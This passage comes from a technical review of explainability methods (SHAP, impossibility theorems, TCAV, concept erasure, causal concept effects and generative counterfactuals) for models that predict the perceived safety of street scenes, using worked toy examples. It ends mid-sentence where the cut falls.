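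Mendoza and colleagues say that regression alone can't capture how an element's influence varies between groups, so they add SHAP. But with a linear model and this way of averaging, SHAP adds no information beyond the coefficients and the averages. They rank elements by average absolute SHAP value, which is the size of an element's coefficient multiplied by how far, on average, its share of the image lies from the mean. Trees and buildings can therefore rank high because they fill much of some photographs and little of others, while a bin, which always covers only a few pixels, needs a very large coefficient to rank high.

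### Two ways to leave a feature out

There are two common ways to fill in the features outside S. Conditional SHAP uses what the known features suggest about the rest:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If a street has many trees, it averages the model's predictions over the dataset's other leafy streets. Interventional SHAP fixes the known features and draws the rest from the whole dataset, regardless of how they usually go together:

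v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations and used marginal expectations as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal expectations are the right definition.

Suppose streets differ in greenery g and upkeep u, each of which is 0 or 1. In the data, half the streets are leafy and well kept (1,1) and half are bare and run down (0,0). People care only about upkeep and score each street 4 + 2u. The models 4 + 2u, 4 + 2g and 4 + g + u all fit these data perfectly, because each gives 6 to every (1,1) street and 4 to every (0,0) street.

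For a street where greenery (g) and upkeep (u) are both 1, the model predicts 6, compared with an average of 5. In conditional SHAP, learning that g = 1 also reveals that u = 1, so the expected prediction rises to 6 and greenery gets the whole point. Learning u afterwards adds nothing. If u comes first, upkeep gets the whole point. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.5, whichever model the researcher fitted. Interventional SHAP sets g to 1 and leaves u at 0 for half the streets and 1 for the other half. Under the model 4 + 2u, the expected prediction then stays at 5, so greenery gets nothing.

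| Fitted model | Conditional SHAP at (1,1): greenery, upkeep | Interventional SHAP at (1,1): greenery, upkeep | Prediction after adding only greenery to a (0,0) street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 2u | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 4 |
| 4 + 2g | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 6 |
| 4 + g + u | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 |

People would still give the greener street a 4. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the models, even though they respond differently to the same change. Interventional SHAP describes each model correctly, but a planner who relied on its description of 4 + 2g would plant trees on a run-down street, where they wouldn't change people's scores. The data don't favour the model that matches people because they contain no leafy, run-down streets.

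The same thing can happen when the target is an image network's score. If the network responds only to upkeep, a share model of 4 + 2g still reproduces all its scores, and the SHAP values still attribute them partly to greenery. A perfect fit on existing photographs therefore doesn't make the explanation faithful to the network. Tang and Law's criticism about correlation applies more to the share-model pipeline than to heatmaps. Interventional SHAP intervenes only on the inputs of a model whose coefficients were estimated from existing streets. Janzing and colleagues state that their causal claims concern a technical system of inputs and outputs, not the world outside the computer.

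Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional SHAP each have their use. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, since conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. They then took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the fitted model had kept only some genes from each correlated group and conditional SHAP spread the credit back over the group. On the imaginary streets, if a researcher had fitted 4 + 2g, upkeep would be on the list with conditional SHAP but not with interventional SHAP.

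*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out a drawback of each version. Conditional SHAP requires a further model of how the features depend on each other, while interventional SHAP tests the model on combinations of features unlike any in its data. In the example, the interventional values depend on what each model predicts for leafy, run-down streets, which do not appear in the data.

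Strongly correlated features cause much the same problem as identical ones, which are rare in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the feature with the highest SHAP value changed between retrained models in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, income ranks first in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. The paper proves that no ranking from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some of them carry nearly the same information. It also notes that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. The rankings change because equally good models differ, as 4 + 2u and 4 + 2g do.

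A researcher could also draw on knowledge from outside the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using a diagram of which features affect which, so that a feature gets credit for the changes it causes in others. If planting trees made residents look after their houses, greenery would get half the credit even under 4 + 2u. If greenery and upkeep went together only because wealthier residents had both, greenery would get none. Such knowledge can also matter for the sign of a value. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a carbohydrate-rich breakfast gets a negative value in a model that predicts diabetes, because the breakfast can explain high blood sugar without diabetes. Most people would know that this does not mean the breakfast protects against diabetes, but a similar error would be harder to spot for fences or road signs, where common sense gives less guidance on whether the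 value should be positive or negative.

### The impossibility theorems

Even with one feature and no confounds, a planner may not be able to tell from a SHAP value whether more greenery would raise or lower a street's score. Suppose a model gives scores of 4, 7 and 4 to streets with 20%, 40% and 60% greenery, and these streets are equally common. The average score is 5, so the SHAP value of greenery at 40% is 7 − 5 = +2, yet going from 40% to 60% lowers the score by 3. If the scores were 0, 7 and 8 instead, the average and the SHAP value at 40% would be the same, but going from 40% to 60% would raise the score by 1.

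Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a user who sees the attributions for one input x and wants to know how the prediction changes when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the user may have to decide between the hypotheses that the prediction rises and that it falls. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

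- It is complete, which means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over a baseline, usually the training data.
- It is linear in a particular sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

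They also assume that feature j is continuous and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, they assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to follow any given pattern inside that range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last assumption.

Call the user's success rate "specificity" when the first hypothesis is true and "sensitivity" when the second is true, taking the worst case over all models in each class. The theorem states that for any rule based on the attributions,

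specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Choosing between the two hypotheses by coin flip gives 0.5 for both rates. Always choosing the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0. The two rates add up to 1 in either case, and no rule based on SHAP values can guarantee a higher total.

The proof constructs two models, one in which feature j's function rises within the user's range and one in which it falls, and gives both the same attribution. Each model adds up separate functions of the features, so completeness and linearity force the attribution of feature j to equal its function's value at xⱼ minus that function's average over the baseline. Outside the user's range, each function continues as a straight line. Some baseline data lie there, so tilting the line can move the average to any level, and hence the attribution to any number, without changing the behaviour near x. The tilts can therefore be chosen to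 make the two attributions equal, and any rule that works from attributions must then treat the models alike. In the greenery example, changing the score at 20% has the same role as tilting the line, because lowering it from 4 to 0 cancels the effect on the average of raising the score at 60% from 4 to 8.

Because a worst-case theorem doesn't show whether such models occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients. The sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They raised and lowered individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the networks' outputs changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost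 every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

They acknowledge that attributions still recover a linear model correctly and that a gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, they recommend changing the input and running the model again. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, enough runs will find any effect above a chosen size. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would show, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move such a model's output by more than 1%. Editing a tree into a photograph and scoring it again is one such run, and it tests the specific change the planner has in mind.

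The Quezon City regressions are linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the coefficient, whose sign shows the direction of the effect. But a linear model can't represent a curved relationship. The best-fitting line through scores of 4, 7 and 4 is flat, so a linear share model would give greenery a SHAP value of zero on every street, even though greenery changes the score by three points.

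Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the argument to decision trees, which predict by sorting cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs. SHAP values are informative in this sense if the tree's depth is limited, but not if the tree can be arbitrarily deep. Plotting SHAP values for many streets would show the hump in the 4, 7, 4 example, where the values would be −1, +2 and −1. But Günther and colleagues show that no finite number of explanations solves the problem for unrestricted models, since the model could behave differently between the plotted points. Most fitted share models probably don't vary that sharply, but this is an assumption that the plot can't confirm. Their result also covers counterfactual explanations.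 A single edited image shows how the network scores that edit, but reveals little about other edits unless the network's output changes gradually.

### Shares that add up to one

Pixel shares add up to 100%, so if greenery goes from 40% to 60% of a photograph, something else has to shrink. In the Stockholm images, buildings, trees, roads, sky, grass, pavements and cars together made up 91% of the average picture, so an added tree will nearly always cover one of the others.

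Interventional SHAP ignores the constraint that an image's shares must total 100%. To test the effect of 60% trees, it combines that figure with the remaining shares from a different street, perhaps 50% buildings and 30% road, and runs the share model on shares that total 140%. *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data* (2022) makes the same objection to partial dependence plots, which vary one feature while averaging over the rest.

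The constraint also makes it unclear which element the score should be attributed to. Suppose that photographs contain only buildings, sky and trees, in shares b, s and t, and that people's score is 8 − 4b. Since b = 1 − s − t, this equals 4 + 4s + 4t. Consider a photograph with 50% buildings, 30% sky and 20% trees, in a city where the averages are 40%, 40% and 20%. With the first formula, buildings get a SHAP value of −0.4 and sky gets zero. With the second, sky gets −0.4 and buildings get zero. A planner would conclude from the first that there is too much building, and from the second that there is too little sky. Showing people a leafy, run-down street would separate the effects of greenery and upkeep, but no experiment can decide between these two formulas, because they give the same score for every possible photograph. Under both, replacing buildings with trees raises the score and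 replacing sky with trees leaves it unchanged.

Share models usually leave out some categories (Mendoza and colleagues used 28 of 150), which loosens the constraint that shares add up to one but doesn't remove it. Low correlations between pairs of features don't rule out collinearity, although Mendoza and colleagues take the generally low correlations between their features as a sign of little collinearity. For example, ten shares that vary equally and add up to one have an average correlation of −0.11, yet any nine of them determine the tenth exactly.

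Statistical methods exist for data like these, where the shares sum to one. *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data* replaces the usual measures with ones that change a single share and adjust the others to keep the total at one. *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) also defines an effect through an explicit change to the whole composition. A planner could then compare the effect of trees replacing ten percentage points of wall with the effect of trees replacing ten points of sky. Adding a tree to a photograph involves the same choice, because the tree must cover something already in the image.

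### SHAP as a source of hypotheses

A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that most of these objections criticize a summary for not being an experiment. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as averages and p-values, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers. Statisticians still find p-values useful, even though people often misread them. But Bordt and colleagues think a summary needs to answer a clear question, and that feature attributions mostly don't. Various methods are all presented as showing which features are "important", yet they disagree about which ones are. Bordt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations in this respect, because these show what would have to change to get a different prediction.

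Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) concede in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that earlier examples of misleading SHAP scores could look artificial, and they construct new ones, including regression models whose output changes smoothly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds more regression examples. All of these models were still built to make a point, so they show that SHAP rankings can mislead, but not how often. The figure of 68% of datasets in *The Attribution Impossibility* is probably more worrying for someone with a real share model.

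Much of the harm comes from how results are worded. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects misreadings from published applied papers, among them the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. In a linear model, that increase changes the prediction by the coefficient, whereas the SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. Mendoza and colleagues write that trees, sky and pavements "increased perceived safety", but their regressions show only that images with more of these got higher scores. A SHAP value of zero is just as easy to misread, because its meaning depends entirely on the choice of v(S), as *Null importance* (2026) explains. A planner who sees a zero for trees may conclude that trees don't matter, when the street has an average number of them.

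SHAP is easier to justify as a way to list things to test. Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results may not be a big problem for exploratory analysis or for finding bugs in code. Chen and colleagues ranked genes to choose which to test further. Spreading credit over correlated features suits this use, because leaving the true cause off the list is worse than testing one extra candidate. For the imaginary streets, the list would contain both greenery and upkeep. A researcher could then show people a bare, run-down street with trees added and the same street with only its upkeep improved, and compare the scores of 4 and 6 to see which of the two mattered.

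## Concept probes and concept-based models

A concept probe examines the image network itself, unlike SHAP values for pixel shares. The concept can be anything a researcher can illustrate with photographs, including graffiti. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The TCAV experiments described here used objects, faces and medical scans rather than streets, but the procedure would be the same for a safety model.

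### How TCAV works

To find a concept activation vector for graffiti, a researcher collects photographs that show graffiti and random street photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures per concept. The researcher runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which are the outputs of that layer's units. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the graffiti side.

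Write a(x) for the layer's activations on photograph x and h for the rest of the network, so that f(x) = h(a(x)). The network's sensitivity to graffiti at x is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

This example uses two units, although real layers have thousands. If v is (0.8, −0.6) and the gradient of the score at some photograph is (−0.5, 0.2), then S is −0.40 − 0.12 = −0.52, so a small step towards graffiti lowers that photograph's safety score.

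The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which the step raises the score:

TCAV = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs)

Kim and colleagues compute the TCAV score, the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity S, over all images of a class, such as zebras. A safety model that outputs a single number has no classes, so the researcher has to choose a set of photographs, perhaps of the lowest-scoring streets. If S for graffiti is positive for 18 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.18, and moving the model's activations slightly towards graffiti lowers the predicted safety of nearly all the others. The TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so −0.52 and −0.001 count equally.

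Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random photographs each time, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the choice of random photographs changes both the vector and the score. Larger samples make the sensitivities more stable, but the TCAV score can keep fluctuating if many photographs have a sensitivity of about zero, where a tiny change flips the sign. *α-TCAV* (2026) addresses this by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one.

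In their main test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written across the bottom. The word always matched the picture for one network and was wrong progressively more often for the other three. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the word, they measured its accuracy on pictures without words. TCAV agreed closely with this measure for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people judged the same thing from heatmaps and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

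### Readable but unused

The accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether graffiti can be detected from a layer's activations, but not whether the network uses graffiti to compute the safety score. Graffiti is visible in the photograph, so early layers will probably carry some trace of it, which later layers may discard.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem using a network that classifies skin lesions. They pasted a microscope-lens artefact into test images only, so the network could not have learned to rely on it, then raised the artefact's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network did not change, but the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, a linear probe ranked employment status as the most important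 concept after age. But a statistical test found no significant dependence of the network's output on employment status after controlling for age and the other leading concepts.

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together and assigns any variance they share to the strongest contributor. It assigned the microscope artefact less than 1%. It also indicated that a network trained to detect binge drinking relied mainly on sex. When the researchers retrained that network on data where sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence for ICON as a screening tool. But assigning shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention. The researchers describe ICON as observational and recommend following it with targeted tests.

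### What else a greenery direction carries

A concept vector points towards whatever distinguishes the example photographs, which may include more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions because the two often occur together in photographs of men. Moving an image's activations along the necktie vector could therefore add a moustache. A "greenery" vector made from photographs of leafy streets may also point towards wealth or good upkeep.

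For example, in the imaginary streets from the SHAP section, greenery g and upkeep u are either both 1 or both 0. Suppose that the three models from that section, 4 + 2u, 4 + 2g and 4 + g + u, are image networks, and that one unit of the layer carries g and the other u. A classifier that separates leafy from bare streets has the normal vector (0.71, 0.71), because both units distinguish the groups equally well. The networks' gradients with respect to (g, u) are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the sensitivity to "greenery" is 1.41 and the TCAV score is 1.0 for all three, even though 4 + 2u ignores greenery.

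Better example photographs would fix this. TCAV doesn't require them to come from the training data, so a researcher could compare leafy, run-down streets with bare, run-down ones. The greenery vector would then be (1, 0), and the sensitivities would be 0, 2 and 1. Erogullari and colleagues instead adjust the vectors for different concepts to make them more nearly perpendicular, and in their tests the adjusted vectors separated the images almost as well as before. That can help when two concepts partly overlap, but for the imaginary streets the greenery and upkeep vectors are identical, so the data give no reason to prefer one perpendicular pair over another.

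Tang and Law are only partly right that concept methods such as TCAV "remain correlational unless paired with explicit interventions". TCAV's derivative is itself an intervention, since it measures the effect of adding a small amount of the concept direction v to the activations while the rest of the network stays fixed. The correlation enters earlier, when the classifier learns v from photographs in which graffiti or greenery appears alongside other things. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) identifies the same problem, noting that researchers find TCAV's directions "with no causal considerations".

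Even with a clean vector, the derivative, like a gradient map, is reliable only for very small changes. The shifted activations also needn't match those of any possible photograph. TCAV therefore tests how the score responds to a small change in the network's activations, which is close to the planner's question about an edited photograph but doesn't answer it. Someone could also tamper with the result, as *Concept activation vectors* (2025) demonstrates with an attack on TCAV.

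### Erasing a concept from the activations

A larger intervention removes the concept from a layer and then runs the remaining layers. In a simple version, u is the unit vector from the average activations of photographs without graffiti to the average of those with it, and μ is the overall average. Each photograph's activations become

a′ = a − [u · (a − μ)] u

Both groups then have the same average, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on these photographs. The effect on the score is h(a′) − h(a). *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula that makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

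Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) called this approach *Amnesic Probing* and tried it on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe identified where a phrase began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasure lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across six grammatical and other properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt word prediction.

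A drop in performance after a concept is erased is weak evidence that the network uses that concept, because removing anything from the activations can lower performance. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that the original eraser, which removes hundreds of directions, often failed this control. Erasing each word's grammatical role cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%, but erasing random directions cut it to 5%. With mean projection, which is closely related to the formula above, accuracy was 79% after the targeted erasure and 94% after the random one. This problem is less of a concern for the phrase-boundary result, since an eraser that removes too much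 should make a concept look more important than it is.

Erasure can't separate greenery from upkeep on the imaginary streets either. The formula moves both (1, 1) and (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so all three networks give every street a 5. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the erased labels back to the network, retrain its later layers and check whether performance recovers. Here it would recover even for the network that uses only upkeep, because the greenery and upkeep labels are identical on these streets.

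He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a more general limit. Suppose 80% of leafy streets look safe but only 30% of bare ones do. Ideally, erasing greenery would make leafy and bare streets alike on average among the safe-looking streets, with activations m₁, and also among the unsafe-looking ones, with activations m₀. The averages for all leafy streets and all bare streets would then be

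0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀

which differ by 0.5(m₁ − m₀). Ordinary erasure requires this difference to be zero, and so m₁ must equal m₀. The activations would then no longer separate safe-looking from unsafe-looking streets on average. An eraser that preserves some of that separation must leave greenery readable among the safe-looking streets, the unsafe-looking streets or both. He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image networks with 85 pairs of facial attributes, and the supposedly erased attribute remained readable in this way in all four.

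Switching a concept to its opposite seems to work better than erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how completely each intervention method changed the target property of BERT's activations and how little it changed another property. No method was reliable at every layer, but those that switched the property, for example from singular to plural, did better than those that erased it. Activation patching takes the switched activations from a second input that differs in the property (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). For graffiti, that would require a photograph of the same wall without the graffiti.

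### The causal concept effect

Given such a pair of photographs, there is no need to open the network at all. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C as the average difference in output between images with and without it, when everything else stays the same:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

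The "do" marks an intervention on the concept. On the imaginary streets, the effect of greenery is 0 for the network 4 + 2u, 2 for the network 4 + 2g, and 1 for the network 4 + g + u.

In their simplest experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. When they recoloured each test bar, the network's answers stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

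They attribute this to the correlation between colour and orientation, which is probably a large part of the explanation. But the two numbers also measure different things. If the network responded to colour in the same direction every time, but only slightly, the TCAV score would be 1.0 and the causal effect would round to zero. Both would be correct, but a planner could learn only from the causal effect that the change wasn't worth making.

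Street scenes can't be edited as cleanly as coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues also trained an image generator to produce versions of an image with and without a concept. They tested it on photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting an object into them so that they could calculate its true effect. In one setting the true effect was 0.69. Comparing pairs of wholly generated images gave an estimate of 0.65, but altering existing photographs gave only 0.35. A planner would need the second method, since it starts from a particular street. This method did better on faces, where its estimates for blonde hair were close to those from another image generator.

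The generator can also learn the correlations that the method is meant to remove. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds cars when it is set to add bicycles. The average effect can also hide differences between streets. If graffiti lowered the score of a shuttered street by one point and raised the score of a street known for its murals by one point, the average effect would be zero.

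Changing the input lets researchers run the same altered images through several networks. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) argues that its method allows comparisons between independently trained models because it regenerates the input. For perceived safety, researchers could directly test whether power cables lower a convolutional network's score but not a transformer's.

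### Models that score through readable features

A researcher could also build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts from the photograph, such as graffiti 0.9 and greenery 0.2, and then computes its output from those estimates alone. *Concept activation vectors* notes that this typically reduces accuracy. To check which concepts matter, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes those that contributed most to a prediction and tests whether this worsens the model's output more than removing the same number at random.

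*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* uses written captions as a readable step between the image and the risk estimate. The system stored a caption written by a vision-language model for each of 654,115 images of Manchester and Huddersfield. It then reduced each caption to six numbers. One measured whether the tone was positive or negative, and the other five measured how much of the caption belonged to each of five topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. A classifier trained on only 49 photographs rated for fear of crime used these numbers to label each image as low, neutral or high perceived risk.

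On those 49 photographs, the paper compared methods by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three classes equally and has a maximum of 1. The six topic and tone numbers scored 0.698, while classifying directly from CLIP, a network's numerical summary of the image, scored 0.796. Six numbers based on how often words occurred in the same captions scored 0.830, so the loss came from the topics and tone rather than from using text. The paper claims only that captions can match CLIP, which is sensible with so few photographs. On 99 Place Pulse images, the topics and tone scored 0.700 and CLIP 0.696, so using readable features did not measurably lower the score there.

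These benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well the system predicts local judgements. Participants in a field study rated 494 of the Huddersfield images, and the system's risk classes correlated at 0.262 with their average ratings. The highest correlation possible, given how much the raters disagreed, was about 0.737. An alternative version scored 0.840 on the benchmark, compared with 0.584 for the system in use, but its correlation with the field ratings was slightly lower, at 0.250.

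In one of the paper's examples, the system classified a street as high risk. The caption mentions graffiti, but the topic containing "graffiti", "building" and "wall" has a weight of only 0.092, while the topic containing "city", "empty" and "walking" has 0.883. The paper concludes that the model is responding to emptiness and enclosure more than to graffiti. That doesn't follow from the weights, which describe how the caption divides among the topics. A topic with a small weight can still decide the class if the classifier is very sensitive to it.

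Changing the caption would test this directly. If t(x) is the caption of photograph x and c is everything that happens to the caption afterwards, the system's output is c(t(x)). A researcher could delete the mention of graffiti to get a caption t* and calculate c(t*) − c(t(x)), treating the three classes as numbers. This is a proper intervention on the last step. It can also expose mistakes in that step, such as the topic model treating captions almost identically whether they say that vegetation blocks visibility or that it does not.

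To test how the whole system responds to a clean wall, a researcher would remove the graffiti from the photograph, caption it again and compare the two risk classes. The effect is c(t(x′)) − c(t(x)), where x′ is the photograph of the clean wall. Deleting a word from the original caption doesn't measure this effect, because the new caption might differ in more than one word. It might have "calm" instead of "isolated", or include a doorway that the first caption left out. The captions still come from an opaque network, and part of the safety judgement may already happen there. One stored caption describes a place as "somewhat isolated due to the dense greenery", which is an interpretation as well as a description. If the captions vary from run to run, the researcher should also recaption the original photograph several times to see how often the class changes without any edit.

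## Counterfactual street images from generative models

Generative models produce pictures, so they can show a planner what a street might look like with a higher score. Researchers usually frame this as a counterfactual question: what is the smallest change to the photograph that would alter the model's output? Suppose a safety model gives a street 3.0 and a planner wants to know what would raise it to 5.0. With x as the original photograph, x′ as the changed one and T as the target score, the answer is the x′ that minimises

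(f(x′) − T)² + λ‖x′ − x‖

The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving away from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, any photograph that scores 5.0 would be a valid solution, including one of a different city.

### Why the smallest change is invisible

A search over pixels usually gives a useless answer, because it can raise the safety score through changes too small to see. A photograph 224 pixels high and wide contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually between 0 and 255. Suppose that changing a typical value by one step moves the score by 0.00002 points. If the search changes every value by one step in whichever direction helps, the score rises by about 150,528 × 0.00002, or 3.0 points, which is more than the planner asked for.

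Researchers call such changes adversarial because an attacker could use them to fool a network. They are faithful in a narrow sense, since the network does give the altered photograph a higher score, and they expose a weakness in the network. But the photograph still shows the same treeless street, so people would judge it as they did before, and the planner would not learn what to build.

### Searching among street scenes

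Before writing the lever study with Tang, Stephen Law tried to restrict the counterfactual search to images that look like streets. *Explaining holistic image regressors and classifiers in urban analytics with plausible counterfactuals* (Law, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) used Google Street View images of Greater London, one from the middle of each street. Its models predicted how much of each image was tree, building or sky, rather than safety. The training labels came from SegNet, a segmentation network that labels 91% of pixels correctly. Simple targets like these are useful for testing a method, because a good explanation of a tree model should show trees.

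The method relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder E compresses the photograph's 150,528 values into a latent code z of 1,568 numbers, and a generator G redraws the photograph from the code. Because G learned to draw London streets from short codes, it can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of tiny pixel changes. A counterfactual then takes four steps:

1. Encode the photograph as z = E(x).
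2. Find the code z′ that minimises (M(z′) − T)² + λ‖z′ − z‖₁. Here M is a regression that predicts the tree, building or sky share from the code, and ‖z′ − z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the code's numbers.
3. Decode z′ with G, which gives a rather blurry picture.
4. Enhance the picture with StarGAN v2, a network that converts images from one style to another, in this case from low resolution to high.

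M is linear, so a code with two numbers is enough to show how the second step behaves. Suppose the numbers have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted tree share is 0.10, T is 0.50 and λ is 0.1. Raising the first number by 0.75 brings the prediction to 0.25 and cuts the total penalty from 0.16 to about 0.14. Raising it further, or changing the second number at all, would increase the penalty.

The search therefore stops short of its target, in this case by λ/(2 × 0.2) = 0.25. This may be why Law and colleagues could set T as high as 5, or 500% sky, although a picture cannot exceed 100%. In practice T controls how strongly the search changes the image. They chose both λ = 100 and the value of T for the user study by looking at the pictures.

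A linear M has the same weights for every photograph, so the ideal solution moves every street in the same latent direction, much as adding a concept vector would, and only the distance differs. A more complicated M could produce different changes for different streets, but Law and colleagues preferred the linear version because it was quick to compute and gave plausible pictures.

A researcher could fit a new M to safety scores without retraining the autoencoder, but this would explain the new M rather than an existing safety network. To explain an existing network f, the search would have to minimise (f(G(z′)) − T)² plus the distance penalty. The result would then depend on both what f responds to and what G can render. If G rendered power cables badly, cables might never appear in the explanations, even if they strongly affected the score.

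### Changes that arrive together

The London counterfactuals mostly changed the intended features. Edits to increase trees added foliage along the sides of the street, edits to increase buildings made existing ones taller, and edits to increase sky removed buildings. The images also had obvious faults. New storeys lacked windows, tree shadows emerged from the sky, and road markings became distorted once the predicted tree share passed 0.23.

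Features other than the one being varied also changed. In one series of images with more and more sky, a vehicle began to vanish once the predicted sky share passed 0.30. Law and colleagues explain this by noting that streets with more sky tend to have lower building density and therefore fewer vehicles. In a building series, trees on the left gradually disappeared before a floor appeared on the right.

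Some of this is unavoidable, because extra sky has to replace something. But vehicles on the road don't block the sky, and they disappear because the system learned which things appear together in London. If a safety model gave the new picture a higher score, nobody could tell whether the sky, the lower buildings or the empty road had raised it.

An earlier method, by Joglekar and others, also edited a latent code but then retrieved the most similar real photograph, which avoids the visual faults of generated images. However, when Law and colleagues retrieved the real photographs nearest to one of their own counterfactuals, they found streets with similar vegetation but different architecture and vehicles, so a planner comparing one of these with the original would be comparing two different places.

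### Scoring a redrawn photograph

Redrawing a photograph can change a model's prediction even if nobody has edited the scene. Law and colleagues passed photographs through the autoencoder and the enhancer without changing the codes, then compared M's predictions for the redrawn and original images. They then retrained M on a dataset they had doubled in size by adding a redrawn copy of each image.

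| Predicted share | R² between predictions on originals and on redrawn copies | The same, after augmented training | R² between predictions on originals and SegNet's labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.127 | 0.780 | 0.717, 0.721 |
| Building | 0.219 | 0.833 | 0.753, 0.737 |
| Sky | 0.577 | 0.861 | 0.806, 0.779 |

An R² of 0.127 means that using the redrawn copy's score to predict the original's was barely better than guessing the average original score. The same regression predicted the labels of real photographs fairly well, so a model that is accurate on photographs may not score generated images reliably.

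Suppose a safety model gives a photograph 5.0, a redrawn copy 4.4 and a redrawn version with an added tree 4.9. Compared with the photograph, the tree seems to lower the score by 0.1. Compared with the redrawn copy, it raises the score by 0.5. If x̃ is the copy, the score shift splits into two parts:

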